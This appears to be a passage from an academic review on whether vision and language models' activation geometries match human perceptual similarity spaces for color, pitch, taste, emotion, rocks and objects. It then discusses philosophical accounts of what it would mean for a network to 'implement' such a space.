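Part of ViT-B's improvement also did not depend on human judgments. When it learned from a version of SigLIP that had not been fitted to people's choices, its correlation for the mixed objects still rose from 0.09 to 0.42. In any case, results from a network that has learned from people's judgments show that a network can acquire distances much closer to people's, but they can't show that ordinary training produces a psychological space.

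However, a network can match human judgments closely without being trained on them. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, trained networks from scratch to sort ImageNet into as few as two classes. To make eight classes, they found the three directions in which CLIP's activations varied most and split the photographs at the median of each. They compared the networks with the THINGS judgments by ordinary RSA, without any fitting. They chose the best layer using 370 objects and calculated the score from the other 1,484, so that choosing among many layers wouldn't inflate it.

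The eight-class network matched people's similarity judgments better than every pretrained network in the comparison, including CLIP itself and the more recent DINOv3. Eight handmade classes, based on whether things are natural, small and found indoors, also produced a better match than the usual 1,000 categories.

This is better evidence than a fitted match that a network can develop humanlike distances by itself, although CLIP or human judgment supplied the classes. But a network that learns only eight broad classes may score well mainly because it separates animals, food and vehicles, as people do. Mehta and Bonner report that the advantage holds for all ten groups of objects they examined. Their check includes each object's similarities to objects outside its group, so it doesn't establish that the network matches people's distances among animals or among tools.

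### Shared and unshared dimensions

A correlation between two tables can't identify the properties on which people and a network agree. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) looked for these properties by giving a version of VGG the same odd-one-out task as people (*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*). For any three images, they treated the pair with the largest inner product in the network's last hidden layer as the most similar and the third image as the odd one out. They collected 20 million such choices for 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects.

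They then used the same method to derive one space from the network's choices and another from people's 4.7 million choices. The method allows no negative values and pushes most values to zero, so each object has only a few properties and the dimensions are easier to interpret. It found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

The similarities in the two spaces had a Pearson correlation of 0.55. When Mahner and colleagues paired each human dimension with the most similar network dimension, the pairs' correlations declined gradually from a maximum of 0.80. It took 40 network dimensions to account for 95 percent of the overall match, so the match didn't depend on just a few good pairs.

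Even well-matched dimensions differed in content. One pair seemed to stand for animals, but some animals had very low values on the network's dimension, while cages and mesh had high ones. Another pair seemed to stand for string, but the network's dimension also included objects that weren't stringlike, perhaps because they were thin and curved.

Two raters classified each dimension as visual, semantic, mixed or unclear, without knowing which dimensions came from people. The dimensions from people were mainly semantic, such as being food. The network had many more visual or mixed dimensions, such as being round or being both green and organic. Four other networks showed the same tendency, though it was weaker in CLIP. The raters agreed on 82 percent of the dimensions, and a separate analysis based on text showed a similar pattern, so the difference is unlikely to result from how the raters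 labelled the dimensions.

Mahner and colleagues also removed dimensions one at a time to find which mattered most for each choice. In a sizable fraction of cases, people and the network chose the same odd one out on the basis of different dimensions. Agreement on the choices therefore isn't enough to establish the implementation claim, even when the same task produced both spaces. VGG's dimensions approximate some of the human ones, but its space isn't just the human space with a few dimensions stretched.

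### Rocks, one axis at a time

Rocks have fewer obvious everyday categories than the objects in THINGS. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) used 360 photographs of rocks, 12 for each of 30 types, which make 64,620 pairs. People had already rated the pairs for similarity from 1 to 9, and in earlier work researchers had used the ratings to build a map of how people see the rocks. The map has eight dimensions, including lightness, grain size, shininess and red–green hue.

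Four vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, rated every pair of rocks on the same scale people used. For CLIP and the image classifier ResNet-50, Sanders and colleagues instead calculated Euclidean distances between activations near the end of the network. They used MDS to make an eight-dimensional map from each model's ratings or distances, and Procrustes alignment to fit it to the human map. They then correlated the rocks' positions on each axis of the two maps.

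They also tested whether each map could predict how people classify rocks. In an earlier experiment, people had learned to sort 120 of the rocks into ten categories. The predictions came from the generalized context model, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky introduced in 1986. It assumes that people compare a new rock with the examples they remember from each category. As in Shepard's law, similarity declines exponentially with distance, sᵢⱼ = e^(−c·dᵢⱼ). If Sᵢⱼ is now the total similarity of rock i to the examples in category J, the probability of choosing that category is

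P(J | i) = (1 − ε) Sᵢⱼ^γ / Σ Sᵢₖ^γ + ε/M,

where the sum runs over all M categories, indexed by K. The sensitivity c sets how fast similarity falls with distance, γ how consistently people choose the most similar category, and ε how often they guess. Suppose there are only two categories, and a rock has a total similarity of 0.6 to the granites and 0.3 to the basalts. If γ is 2 and nobody guesses, the probability of "granite" is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.09), or 80 percent.

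The table gives some of the correlations with the human axes, and the variance in people's classifications that each map explained with only these three adjustable numbers:

| Map | Source | Lightness | Shininess | Red–green hue | Mean of eight axes | Classification variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | ratings | – | – | – | – | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o | ratings | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 89.1% |
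| Llama 4 Scout | ratings | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | ratings | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 75.7% |
| Gemma 3 | ratings | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 74.4% |
| CLIP | activations | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 72.9% |
| ResNet-50 | activations | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 55.0% |

Only the last two rows are direct evidence about activation spaces, and their results are the weakest. ResNet-50's map orders rocks by lightness fairly well but has almost no relation to people's red–green axis. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the vision-language models do better because they process both rocks together and can compare them, whereas the activation distances come from images that the network processed separately. That is plausible, but the vision-language models also differ from the other two networks in size and training.

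ResNet-50 may encode hue despite the near-zero value. An eight-dimensional map keeps only the differences that contribute most to the distances, so a feature with a small effect can disappear from it. For GPT-4o, allowing ten dimensions before the alignment raised the correlation for hue from 0.32 to 0.80. Sanders and colleagues report no such test for ResNet-50, so some of its units may distinguish red from green rocks but have little influence on its overall distances.

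The correlations for single axes also don't measure how much weight each axis has. The alignment stretched or shrank each dimension separately to fit the human map, which is a form of reweighting. This may explain why Qwen2.5-VL has the best average correlation across the axes but predicts classification much worse than Llama 4 Scout. The classification model used each map's own distances, which can be wrong even if the rocks are in nearly the right order on every axis.

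Sanders and colleagues then gave every dimension an adjustable attention weight and added five more dimensions from human ratings. The differences between the maps became much smaller. ResNet-50's map now explained 84.0 percent of the variance, the human map 92.1 percent and GPT-4o's 92.7 percent. But much of ResNet-50's improvement may come from the added human ratings, so the improvement isn't evidence that the network already had the missing dimensions.

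Surprisingly, GPT-4o's ratings predicted people's classifications better than people's own similarity ratings did. Sanders and colleagues think GPT-4o may provide a less noisy version of human perception. The human ratings were noisy, since most pairs had only one or two ratings. But GPT-4o may also recognize some types of rock and rate two rocks as similar because both are granite. The people in the classification experiment had been taught geological categories, so this knowledge could improve the predictions without reflecting how similar the rocks look to a beginner. Sanders and colleagues didn't analyze the activations of any of the four vision-language models, so it isn't known whether any layer in these models arranges the rocks as the model's ratings do.

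## Tests with color, pitch, taste and emotion in language models

An image network may place orange close to red because the pixels of the two patches already have similar values. In a language model trained only on text, the words "red" and "orange" enter as two arbitrary vocabulary items, so if their activations lie close together, the model must have acquired that closeness in training. This makes text-only models useful to test. Researchers can still compare their activations with human perceptual spaces, although the models have never processed a color, a tone or a taste.

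How the researcher writes the color matters, because the three pairs of digits in a hex code such as #FF0000 give the amounts of red, green and blue light. In Kawakita and colleagues' data, distances between these RGB values correlated at 0.60 with people's ratings, so a model could get a respectable score from the digits alone.

### Color words

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared how three language models represent 18 common English color terms with the terms' positions in CIELAB, a standard color space with axes for lightness, green to red, and blue to yellow. In earlier research, 51 people had named 330 color chips, and each term's CIELAB position was the average position of the chips given that name. To represent a term in a model, Abdou and colleagues put it into 366 simple sentences about colored objects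 and averaged its hidden states. They then used Kendall's correlation to compare the similarities between terms in each model with those in CIELAB.

At the best layer, the score was 0.24 for the model BERT and 0.23 for ELECTRA. A score of 0.24 means that two pairs of colors were in the same order in both tables about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. FastText, which has one fixed vector per word, also scored 0.23, and simple statistics on which words occur within three words of each term scored 0.17. By this measure, the language models did hardly better than much simpler methods.

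The match looked far better when Abdou and colleagues fitted a linear map from the models' activations to the chips' CIELAB positions. At the best layers, this map explained 76 to 78 percentage points more of the variance than one fitted to shuffled colors. But each chip's vector was a weighted average of the vectors for the names people had given it, so chips with the same name had almost identical vectors. The map could learn the position of green from some of the green chips and predict roughly that position for the others. Even random vectors for the 18 names would probably do well, and the comparison with shuffled colors wouldn't reveal this, because shuffling also breaks the link between chips and names. A map fitted to the simple word statistics reached 70 to 72 points on the same measure.

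Comparing the two tables is more informative, but CIELAB is a standardized space for an average observer under controlled viewing conditions, not a record of anyone's similarity judgments. It is most useful for small differences and is a rougher guide over a whole set of colors. Loyola and colleagues note that a distance of about 2.3 is just noticeable. For the 93 colors that Kawakita and colleagues used, a network with exactly the distances people reported would have a rank correlation of only 0.71 with CIELAB.

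Abdou and colleagues also found that color terms that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched CIELAB less well, and that terms that describe a wider variety of things matched better. Larger versions of BERT scored higher than smaller ones, from 0.08 for the smallest to 0.24 for the largest. Two models trained on images as well as text did no better than the text-only models in preliminary tests.

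### Ratings in six senses

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, tested what the models answer instead of what their layers contain. They gave three GPT models written descriptions of two stimuli, such as hex codes for colors or frequencies in hertz for tones, and asked for a similarity rating from 0 to 1. Each prompt included three real human ratings as examples. The researchers averaged ten answers per pair and correlated the result with human data:

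| Sense | Best model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Color | GPT-4 | 0.89 |
| Loudness | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

Four of the six human datasets had been published before, so the models' training text may have included them. The pitch and consonant data were new, so memorization can't explain those two scores. Random halves of the human ratings correlated at 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants, which led Marjieh and colleagues to describe GPT-4 as on par with people. But if those correlations weren't corrected for using only half the ratings, a perfect model should correlate with the average of all the ratings at about 0.97 for pitch and 0.79 for consonants. GPT-4 is close to that level for pitch but well below it for consonants.

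In the pitch ratings, similarity generally fell as two tones moved apart, but it jumped at exactly 12 semitones, an octave, as it does for Western listeners. Numerical closeness can't explain this jump. MDS turned the ratings into a spiral with one turn per octave. This is good evidence that the models had learned a fact about how people hear, but they could have learned it as a stated fact, because plenty of text says that notes an octave apart sound alike.

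GPT-4's training on images as well as text doesn't seem to be the reason for its good color score, because its advantage over the other two models was about the same for color (0.15) as for pitch and taste (0.16 each).

Marjieh and colleagues also tested whether the models group colors as people do. People and models chose one of 15 names for each of 330 colors. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance, GPT-4 agreed with English speakers at 0.59, while two groups of English speakers agreed with each other at 0.73. GPT-4 called 46 of the colors turquoise, while people called 15 turquoise. When questioned in Russian, GPT-4 separated dark blue from light blue, as Russian speakers do, although the hex codes were the same as in English.

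*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) reports a similar shortfall when models rate how strongly words relate to each sense. Larger GPT models came closer to the human ratings than smaller ones, but all differed from people more than people differed from each other.

### Four domains, layer by layer

Singh and Chopra took the color, pitch and taste data that Marjieh and colleagues had compiled and looked for the same structure in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their prompts were short and ended with the stimulus. The taste prompt was "The description of taste on tongue given by" followed by a substance such as quinine, and the emotion prompt was "Describe the person who is feeling" followed by a word such as "afraid". At every layer, they measured cosine distances between the last tokens' hidden states, computed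 their rank correlation with the human data, and compared two-dimensional MDS maps by Procrustes alignment.

| Domain | Human reference | Map at the best layer | Later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | Similarity ratings | Circle of hues | Match weakens |
| Pitch | Similarity ratings | Arc ordered by frequency | Arc becomes distorted |
| Taste | How often people confuse tastes | Basic tastes and mixtures in roughly the human arrangement | Match weakens quickly and erratically |
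| Emotion | Ratings of each emotion word on three scales | Pleasant to unpleasant, calm to excited | Match stays fairly stable |

Singh and Chopra conclude that perceptual geometry is transient. It is weak in the first layers, strongest in the middle and weaker again toward the output. Color follows this pattern in three of the four models. In Qwen-3-4B, the match briefly recovers in the deeper layers before falling again. Emotion fits the pattern less well because its match largely persists.

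The weak start is partly due to the method. At the input, the last token's vector contains nothing about earlier tokens, so for a color it reflects only the final piece of the hex code. Color geometry can't appear until later layers have combined the pieces. The decline toward the output could be due to the last token's role in predicting the next word.

Singh and Chopra plot the scores across layers, with intervals from resampling the stimuli. They report neither a noise ceiling nor a correction for choosing the best layer. The smooth rise and fall is only weak evidence against a lucky peak, because neighboring layers have similar activations and a chance match would also change gradually. The intervals may also be misleading. In a resample of ten tastes, about a tenth of all pairs consist of an item and its own copy, and Singh and Chopra mention no step that removes them.

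The emotion reference consists of ratings of single words for pleasantness, arousal and dominance, rather than similarity judgments. Singh and Chopra converted these ratings into cosine distances. If they used the raw ratings, which run from 1 to 9, an emotion rated 2 on all three scales would be at distance zero from one rated 8 on all three.

### Why taste scores high and low at once

For taste, the Procrustes score is high but the correlation between the tables is low. Singh and Chopra's interpretation is that the models capture the overall arrangement of tastes without getting the individual pairs right. That is possible, but the two scores also have different starting points. Their Procrustes score is

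score = 1 − residual/2,

where the residual is the sum of squared gaps that remains after the best rotation or reflection. If both maps have been centered and scaled to a total squared size of 1, a perfect fit scores 1, but two unrelated maps don't score 0. The rotation always finds some agreement, and for two random arrangements of ten points the average score is close to 0.4. The rank correlation between unrelated tables averages 0. The Procrustes score also considers only the two dimensions that each map retains, while the correlation uses all the distances.

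The human taste data may hold the correlation down as well. They record how often people mistake one taste for another, converted into similarity by

s(x, y) = √[p(x→y) p(y→x) / (p(x→x) p(y→y))],

where p(x→y) is the proportion of times people call x by the name of y. If people call salt "salt substitute" 20 percent of the time and make the opposite mistake 30 percent of the time, and identify the two correctly 60 and 50 percent of the time, the similarity is √(0.06/0.30), or 0.45. People almost never confuse very different tastes, so such pairs all have similarities near zero. The similarity between quinine and artificial sweetener is 0, and between artificial sweetener and salt it is 0.015. The order of such pairs is mostly noise, but a rank correlation gives it as much weight as any other part of the order.

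Shared wording could explain even the positive part of the taste result. Four of the ten names (sugar, salt-sugar, acid-sugar and quinine-sugar) end in the same word, and Singh and Chopra measured the last token. That word alone could put these four close together, mainly in the early layers, where the taste geometry appeared.

### Color descriptions in ten languages

Loyola and colleagues used people's own descriptions of colors, such as "dark green", instead of hex codes. One collection has 8,521 descriptions in ten languages. Another has 21,364 descriptions in six languages, and these are more fanciful, such as "garden's darkest night". The team compared six models with CIELAB, using a version of CKA in which similarity falls off with distance.

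The match was weak and again transient. On English descriptions, it peaked at about 0.2 between the input and layer 6, then lost roughly 80 percent of its strength by the final layer. These results used an average over all the tokens of a description, so the decline can't just be a peculiarity of the last token. Using only the last token reduced the peak for Gemma-2-2B from 0.20 to 0.03 but raised it for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.21 to 0.24, which makes it hard to compare models in a study that relies on the last token.

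For Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the peak was at layer 0, the input vectors before any processing, so there was no rise like the one in Singh and Chopra's results. The difference makes sense because the vector for "green" can contain color information from the start, whereas a model has to compute the color of a hex code from its digits.

Descriptions with a basic color term, such as "bright red", matched CIELAB about four times as well as those without one, such as "dull teal". Peak scores in the four larger text-only models were 0.31 to 0.40 with a basic term and 0.07 to 0.10 without. Loyola and colleagues take this to mean that perceptual structure appears mainly when the language names a familiar category. But "dark green" and "light green" also share a word, so averaging their tokens brings them together whatever the vector for "green" contains. Since greens also lie together in CIELAB,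 arbitrary vectors for the color terms would produce some of this match. Shuffling only within each color term would show how much of the match remains.

The decline in later layers closely followed a drop in effective rank, a measure of how evenly variance is spread over directions. A few dominant directions could therefore be hiding a color geometry that survives in the others. Classifiers trained on the activations provide some evidence that the models do lose color information, though. In Mistral-7B, a classifier's accuracy at telling warm colors from cool ones reached 96.7 percent at layer 6 and then fell toward the output.

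The models' geometry was more similar across languages than to CIELAB. The average agreement between descriptions of the same colors in two languages was 0.56 to 0.71 at the input, depending on the model, and fell to between 0.29 and 0.56 at the output. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn how languages name colors rather than how colors look. The contrast is suggestive but not entirely fair, because the cross-language comparison is between two sets of activations from the same model, while CIELAB is an external standard.

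### Emotions

In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) used Reddit comments that people had labeled with emotions. They had a model name the emotion in each comment and kept the activations only when it answered correctly. For each pair of emotions, they trained a simple classifier to tell the activations apart and used its accuracy as the distance. If classifiers separate joy from anger 98 percent of the time but joy from love only 70 percent, joy is closer to love than to anger.

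They then made a two-dimensional map of the emotions at each layer and used Procrustes alignment to fit it to human ratings of how pleasant and how arousing each emotion word is. They shuffled the labels 2,000 times to estimate the fit expected by chance. The fit was significant at the 0.05 level in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B, 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B and 34 of 80 layers of Llama-3-70B, compared with about two, two and four layers expected by chance. Maps made from cosine distances between average activations also fit significantly, so the result doesn't depend on the classifiers. The maps are shaped like a V, with neutral at the point and pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms. The human ratings have the same shape, because strongly pleasant or unpleasant emotions tend to be more arousing.

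According to Choi and Weber's summary, Sofroniew and colleagues found similar results in a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main direction of variation among its emotion vectors correlated at 0.81 with pleasantness ratings, and the second correlated at 0.66 with arousal. Both teams also changed activations along emotion directions to see whether the output changed, which tests whether the model uses those directions rather than how they are arranged.

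The main weakness in the evidence for the implementation claim is that these maps contain little of the models' geometry. Twenty emotions can span at most 19 dimensions, and in Gemma-2-9B the variance was spread about as widely as if it were divided equally among 17 dimensions. The average classifier accuracy was above 90 percent in every layer, so most emotions were almost equally far apart. The geometry does include the human plane of pleasantness and arousal, but a layer that used these distances would mostly treat emotions as distinct from one another, and the plane would have only a minor influence.

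The human ratings also capture less than a similarity space would, because the researchers who collected them chose the two scales, pleasantness and arousal, beforehand. People might rate two emotions, perhaps anger and fear, alike on both scales and still find them quite different.

### How word statistics could produce the shapes

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how such shapes could get into a model trained only on text. Their theory begins with word embedding models, which learn one vector per word from how often words occur near each other. For words i and j, let

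Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)],

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the two words occur near each other and PᵢPⱼ is what it would be if they occurred independently. M is positive for words that occur together more often than chance. If the vectors have enough dimensions, training makes the inner product of two word vectors approximately equal to M.

The crucial observation is a symmetry. In Wikipedia, M for two months depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year, so April and May have about the same value as October and November. This is enough to produce a circle. Suppose that for the four seasons, M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighboring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. Apart from a part that all four share, and up to rotation, the vectors must then be

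| Season | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.71 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.71 | −0.22 |
| Autumn | −0.71 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Winter | 0 | −0.71 | −0.22 |

The first two coordinates place the seasons around a circle in the right order, although no sentence has to describe the year as a circle. With more items, the coordinates are waves. If x is an item's position on the cycle, running from −1 to 1, its vector is proportional to

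(a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, …), with aₙ = √[2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)],

where σ sets how slowly M falls with distance. The slowest wave has the largest amplitude and forms the circle, and the faster ones add ripples to it. The predicted shapes fit both word embeddings and the activations of Gemma 2 2B for months and years.

The months still formed a circle in the right order even after Karkada and colleagues removed all information about how often months occur near each other. The order can be recovered from other words, since "ski" occurs more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover it, but number words were not.

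Karkada and colleagues mention the color wheel as another cycle but didn't test it. Their theory fits the finding that simple word statistics matched CIELAB nearly as well as BERT did. It applies less directly to hex codes, because a code like #9B081A is too rare to have useful statistics of its own. A model would first have to relate the digits to more familiar color language.

### A rival explanation or a history?

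A model can have a geometry even if we can explain where it came from. People have a color space, though it too can be traced to the cones of the retina and to learning. The word statistics probably also reflect perception to some extent. People write about red and orange in similar contexts partly because fires, sunsets and autumn leaves contain both. If so, the model learns from text which colors people perceive as similar. Something like this seems to happen in humans, since Abdou and colleagues cite research in which people blind from birth showed a striking understanding of which colors are similar.

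The two explanations make different predictions when the way colors are used in text doesn't match how they look. Black and white, for example, look as different as two colors can, but they often occur together in text, and so do red and green in writing about Christmas. If a model's distances follow the text in such cases, it implements a space of color language that overlaps with people's color space. The poorer match for terms in fixed phrases suggests this. A proper test, which none of these studies ran, would select colors for which word statistics and human ratings disagree, then check which of the two the activations follow.

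Karkada and colleagues mainly explain how a model could acquire the space. Their account doesn't undermine the first half of the implementation claim, that the activations realize the space, but it weakens the argument for the second half, that the model uses the distances to compute. A plain table of word vectors also contains the circle of months, and it doesn't compute anything. Karkada and colleagues believe that language models exploit such shapes, and they cite other researchers' work on arithmetic and line breaks, but their own experiments measure only the geometry. If word statistics produce a color wheel whether or not anything uses it, finding the wheel in a layer is little reason to think that later layers rely on it.

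## What "implements" requires beyond a correlation

Kieval (2022) defends RSA as a tool for studying mechanisms and states the step from correlation to implementation openly. In *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*, Kieval writes that when observers' similarity judgments determine how an RDM is arranged, a strong structural correlation "provides evidence that the activation space implements a representational space". How good that evidence is depends on what "implements" means. The word has at least four possible meanings, and each needs different evidence:

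| Meaning | What it claims about color | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Colors that people find similar have activation patterns that lie close together | A correlation between the RDMs, well above chance and near the noise ceiling |
| Shared dimensions | The layer varies along people's dimensions, such as hue and lightness | A direction in activation space for each human dimension |
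| Use | The network does its task by means of these distances | Performance that gets worse when a researcher disturbs the distances |
| Realization | The activations are the space, described at a lower level | Changes to the activations that alter the network's judgments as the space predicts, and the reverse |

### A match with a dimension missing

If the Euclidean distances between a network's activations were exactly proportional to the distances in the human psychological space, the network's points would be a copy of the human points, possibly rotated, reflected or rescaled. Every human dimension would then exist as some direction in the activation space. Real matches are never exact, and the correlation can be high even when the network lacks one of the human dimensions.

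Suppose people's psychological space places dark red, light red, dark green and light green at the corners of a rectangle, with sides of 10 units for lightness and 4 for hue. A network that responds only to lightness has a distance of 10 for every pair that differs in lightness and 0 for the two pairs that differ only in hue. Its distances have a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with people's, even though it doesn't distinguish red from green.

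A low score doesn't rule out shared dimensions either, so a researcher has to test for them separately. For example, the researcher can use items that differ in hue but not in lightness, or compare the two spaces one dimension at a time, as in the studies of rocks and everyday objects.

### Do two spaces need the same dimensions?

Philosophers argued about this before RSA existed. In 1989 Paul Churchland proposed that a neural network's activation space represents similarity of meaning as closeness between activation patterns. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that this theory needs a way to tell when two people have the same space. They thought two spaces could be the same only if their dimensions had the same meaning. But the theory was supposed to explain when something in one person's mind means the same as something in another's.

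As Kieval recounts it, Churchland replied that a point gets its content from its position relative to all the other meaningful points in its space. A pattern stands for red roughly because it lies near the pattern for orange and far from the one for green. Patterns in two networks can then both stand for red even if the networks have different numbers of units.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, made this idea measurable. They accepted that the content of a point depends on its relations to other points, but argued that we can compare such relations across spaces. They correlated the Euclidean distances between activation patterns in one network with those in another, much as RSA does. Kieval notes that the 2008 paper on RSA cites their work as an inspiration.

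To test the method, they trained small networks to sort 627 color samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They gave the networks four different input codes, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. Three were based on measurements of the light from each sample at 12 wavelengths, written as decimals, as binary numbers or as bumps of activity spread over several units. The fourth was the sample's serial number. The samples were numbered in order of color, so this number gave some information about the category but none about the light.

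In the first experiment, every network had three hidden units, and five networks learned from each code. Distances in networks trained on the same code correlated above 0.87. Correlations between networks trained on different light-based codes were above 0.8, and correlations between those networks and the ones trained on serial numbers were somewhat lower. The agreement across light-based codes is less surprising than it looks, because the distances between inputs already correlated at nearly 1 between two of these codes and at about 0.6 between the third code and each of those two.

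The second experiment used one light-based code and a version of the serial numbers, and varied the number of hidden units. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn. Those with three to ten had an average correlation of 0.93 with other networks that used the same code. But their hidden layers correlated with their own inputs at only 0.23 for the light measurements and 0.33 for the serial numbers. This is good evidence that two spaces with different numbers of axes can have nearly the same geometry, and it answers the part of Fodor and Lepore's objection about comparison.

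However, networks trained on light measurements correlated with networks trained on serial numbers at only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think the shorter training in this experiment is the most likely cause. But both kinds of network had learned to sort the same five colors. Either they don't share the concept of red, or two systems can share a concept without having similar distances. If the second is true, the correlation isn't a reliable measure of shared content.

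High correlations are also ambiguous. Suppose two networks each group the samples into the same five tight clusters, all equally far apart. Their distances would correlate at 1, but neither network would place red closer to yellow than to blue.

### What the correlation of distances left open

Laakso and Cottrell's method has no correlation threshold above which two networks count as having the same content. It also doesn't determine what the points represent. Twelve evenly spaced hues and the twelve months can form identical circles, and we can identify the color circle only from the researcher's labels. Those labels come from the stimuli that caused the activations, so the method depends on a link to the outside world that the distances don't provide.

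Fodor and Lepore further objected to Churchland in 1999 that if the content of each point depends on all the other contentful points, then the identity of those points depends on still others, and no point's content can be fixed first. Strictly speaking, we could then compare only whole spaces, not one person's red with another's. Learning the word "turquoise" would also change the meaning of every other color word a person knew.

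The usual solution, according to Kieval, is to assign content to clusters instead of exact positions. If the same red samples form one cluster in each of two networks, both clusters can represent red, whatever else the spaces contain. That may be enough for a theory of concepts, but not for the implementation claim, because a psychological space consists of the arrangement of the clusters. Two networks can have a separate cluster for every color and still arrange the clusters differently, as the visual areas V1 and V4 do.

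### Some relation always fits

There is also a danger that correspondence is too easy to find. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, adopts a definition from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Internal states v correspond structurally to a set of items if there is a function f that assigns the states to the items, a relation V among the states and a relation H among the items, such that for every two states

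V(vᵢ, vⱼ) holds exactly when H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)) holds.

Let the items be red, orange, green and blue, and let H be "people rate these two less than 5 apart". In the invented ratings, H holds only between red and orange and between green and blue. The "states" can be four coins in a drawer. We assign one coin to each color, in order, and define V to hold only between the first and second coins and between the third and fourth. The coins now correspond structurally to the colors.

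The mathematician Max Newman raised this problem in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who held that we can know only the structure of the physical world. If any relation counts, then given enough things, some relation among them will always have the right structure. *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science* (Kleiner, 2024) makes the same point about matching experiences to brain states. If only one side comes with a structure, a researcher can define the other side's structure so that any assignment preserves it, which makes the claim that the two sides match empty.

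Choosing the metric before looking at the ratings makes a match informative. Suppose a researcher chooses Euclidean distance in a network's last hidden layer. The network could easily have ordered the pairs of colors differently from people. The metric also gives a distance for a fifth color, whereas the relation among the coins is only a list of pairs and doesn't cover a fifth coin.

For the brain, *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness* follows Russell in separating relevant structural similarities from accidental ones. It takes the relevant relations to be similarity between experiences and distance between patterns of neural activity. This rules out arbitrary relations like the one among the coins, but there are many possible distances between neural patterns, and the paper acknowledges that choosing among them is not simple.

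In practice, Newman's problem is a matter of degree. A researcher who tries hundreds of RDMs, or who fits a full matrix of weights, has much more freedom to choose a relation than one who commits to a single metric, though not unlimited freedom. A match found this way is therefore weaker evidence that the network implements the psychological space.

Even with a metric chosen in advance, the network itself may not respond to the distances that the researcher measures.

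### Using the correspondence

According to Shea, a structural correspondence can make something a representation only if the system exploits that correspondence. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) applies this condition to language models and divides it into two questions.

The first requirement is causal sensitivity, which means that the relations among the internal states must affect later processing. In an example from Shea, neurons might differ slightly in color, and their shades might mirror relations among things in the environment. The shades would still represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them. The second requirement is success relevance, which means that the match must help explain how the system succeeds at what it does. The distances between activity patterns in a frog's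 brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain uses those distances, the match doesn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

It's easy to mistake the use of individual states for the use of their relations. Artiga discusses a light-sensitive cell whose firing rate changes with the intensity of the light. We could explain everything the cell does for the animal by listing the intensity each firing rate stands for and the effect that rate has. The list wouldn't include the relations between the rates, and we could change those relations without making the system work any worse, as long as each rate still corresponded to one intensity and had the same effect.

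The same can be true of a network that names colors. Its next layer might have a separate detector for each of the patterns for red, orange, green and blue. If we rearranged the four patterns and adjusted the detectors to match, the network would name the colors as before, although its RDM would be completely different. This network has the geometry but doesn't use it to name colors. A network that names a new shade after the nearest of the four patterns does use it, so if its distances didn't match people's, it would name some shades differently than people do.

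Artiga describes a test, proposed earlier by Shea and others, for telling such cases apart. If strengthening the correspondence between internal and external relations makes the system more likely to succeed, and weakening it makes success less likely, that is some evidence that the system exploits the correspondence. The researcher has to keep the effect of each individual state the same, because otherwise any damage to the states would look like evidence that their relations matter.

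Shea's own condition is stricter than this test, because some component of the system must respond to the relation itself. In Artiga's example, a bee that has learned to associate yellow with nectar does better if the strength of the connection in its brain reflects a lasting link between yellow flowers and nectar. But probably nothing in the bee measures that strength, so this case passes the test without meeting Shea's condition. A better candidate is a mechanism the brain may use to keep track of which features belong to the same object. On this hypothesis, cells that respond to "yellow" and "round" fire in synchrony when one object has both features, and other cells detect the synchrony.

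Whether a network meets the condition can depend on how strict the condition is. When an image network processes a red patch, the pattern for orange isn't present, so no component can measure the distance between them. The distance can still affect processing through the weights, because a pattern close to the one for red will usually have similar effects on the next layer. An ordinary color classifier might therefore pass Artiga's test but fail Shea's condition. A transformer is different because self-attention can combine the vectors of two words in the same text. Williams suggests this as one way a model might compare them, but leaves it to future experiments to test whether models do.

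The looser standard seems sufficient for the implementation claim. Someone who calls a new shade "red" because it looks like other reds needn't be measuring distances either. It is enough that the answer would have been different if the distances had been different.

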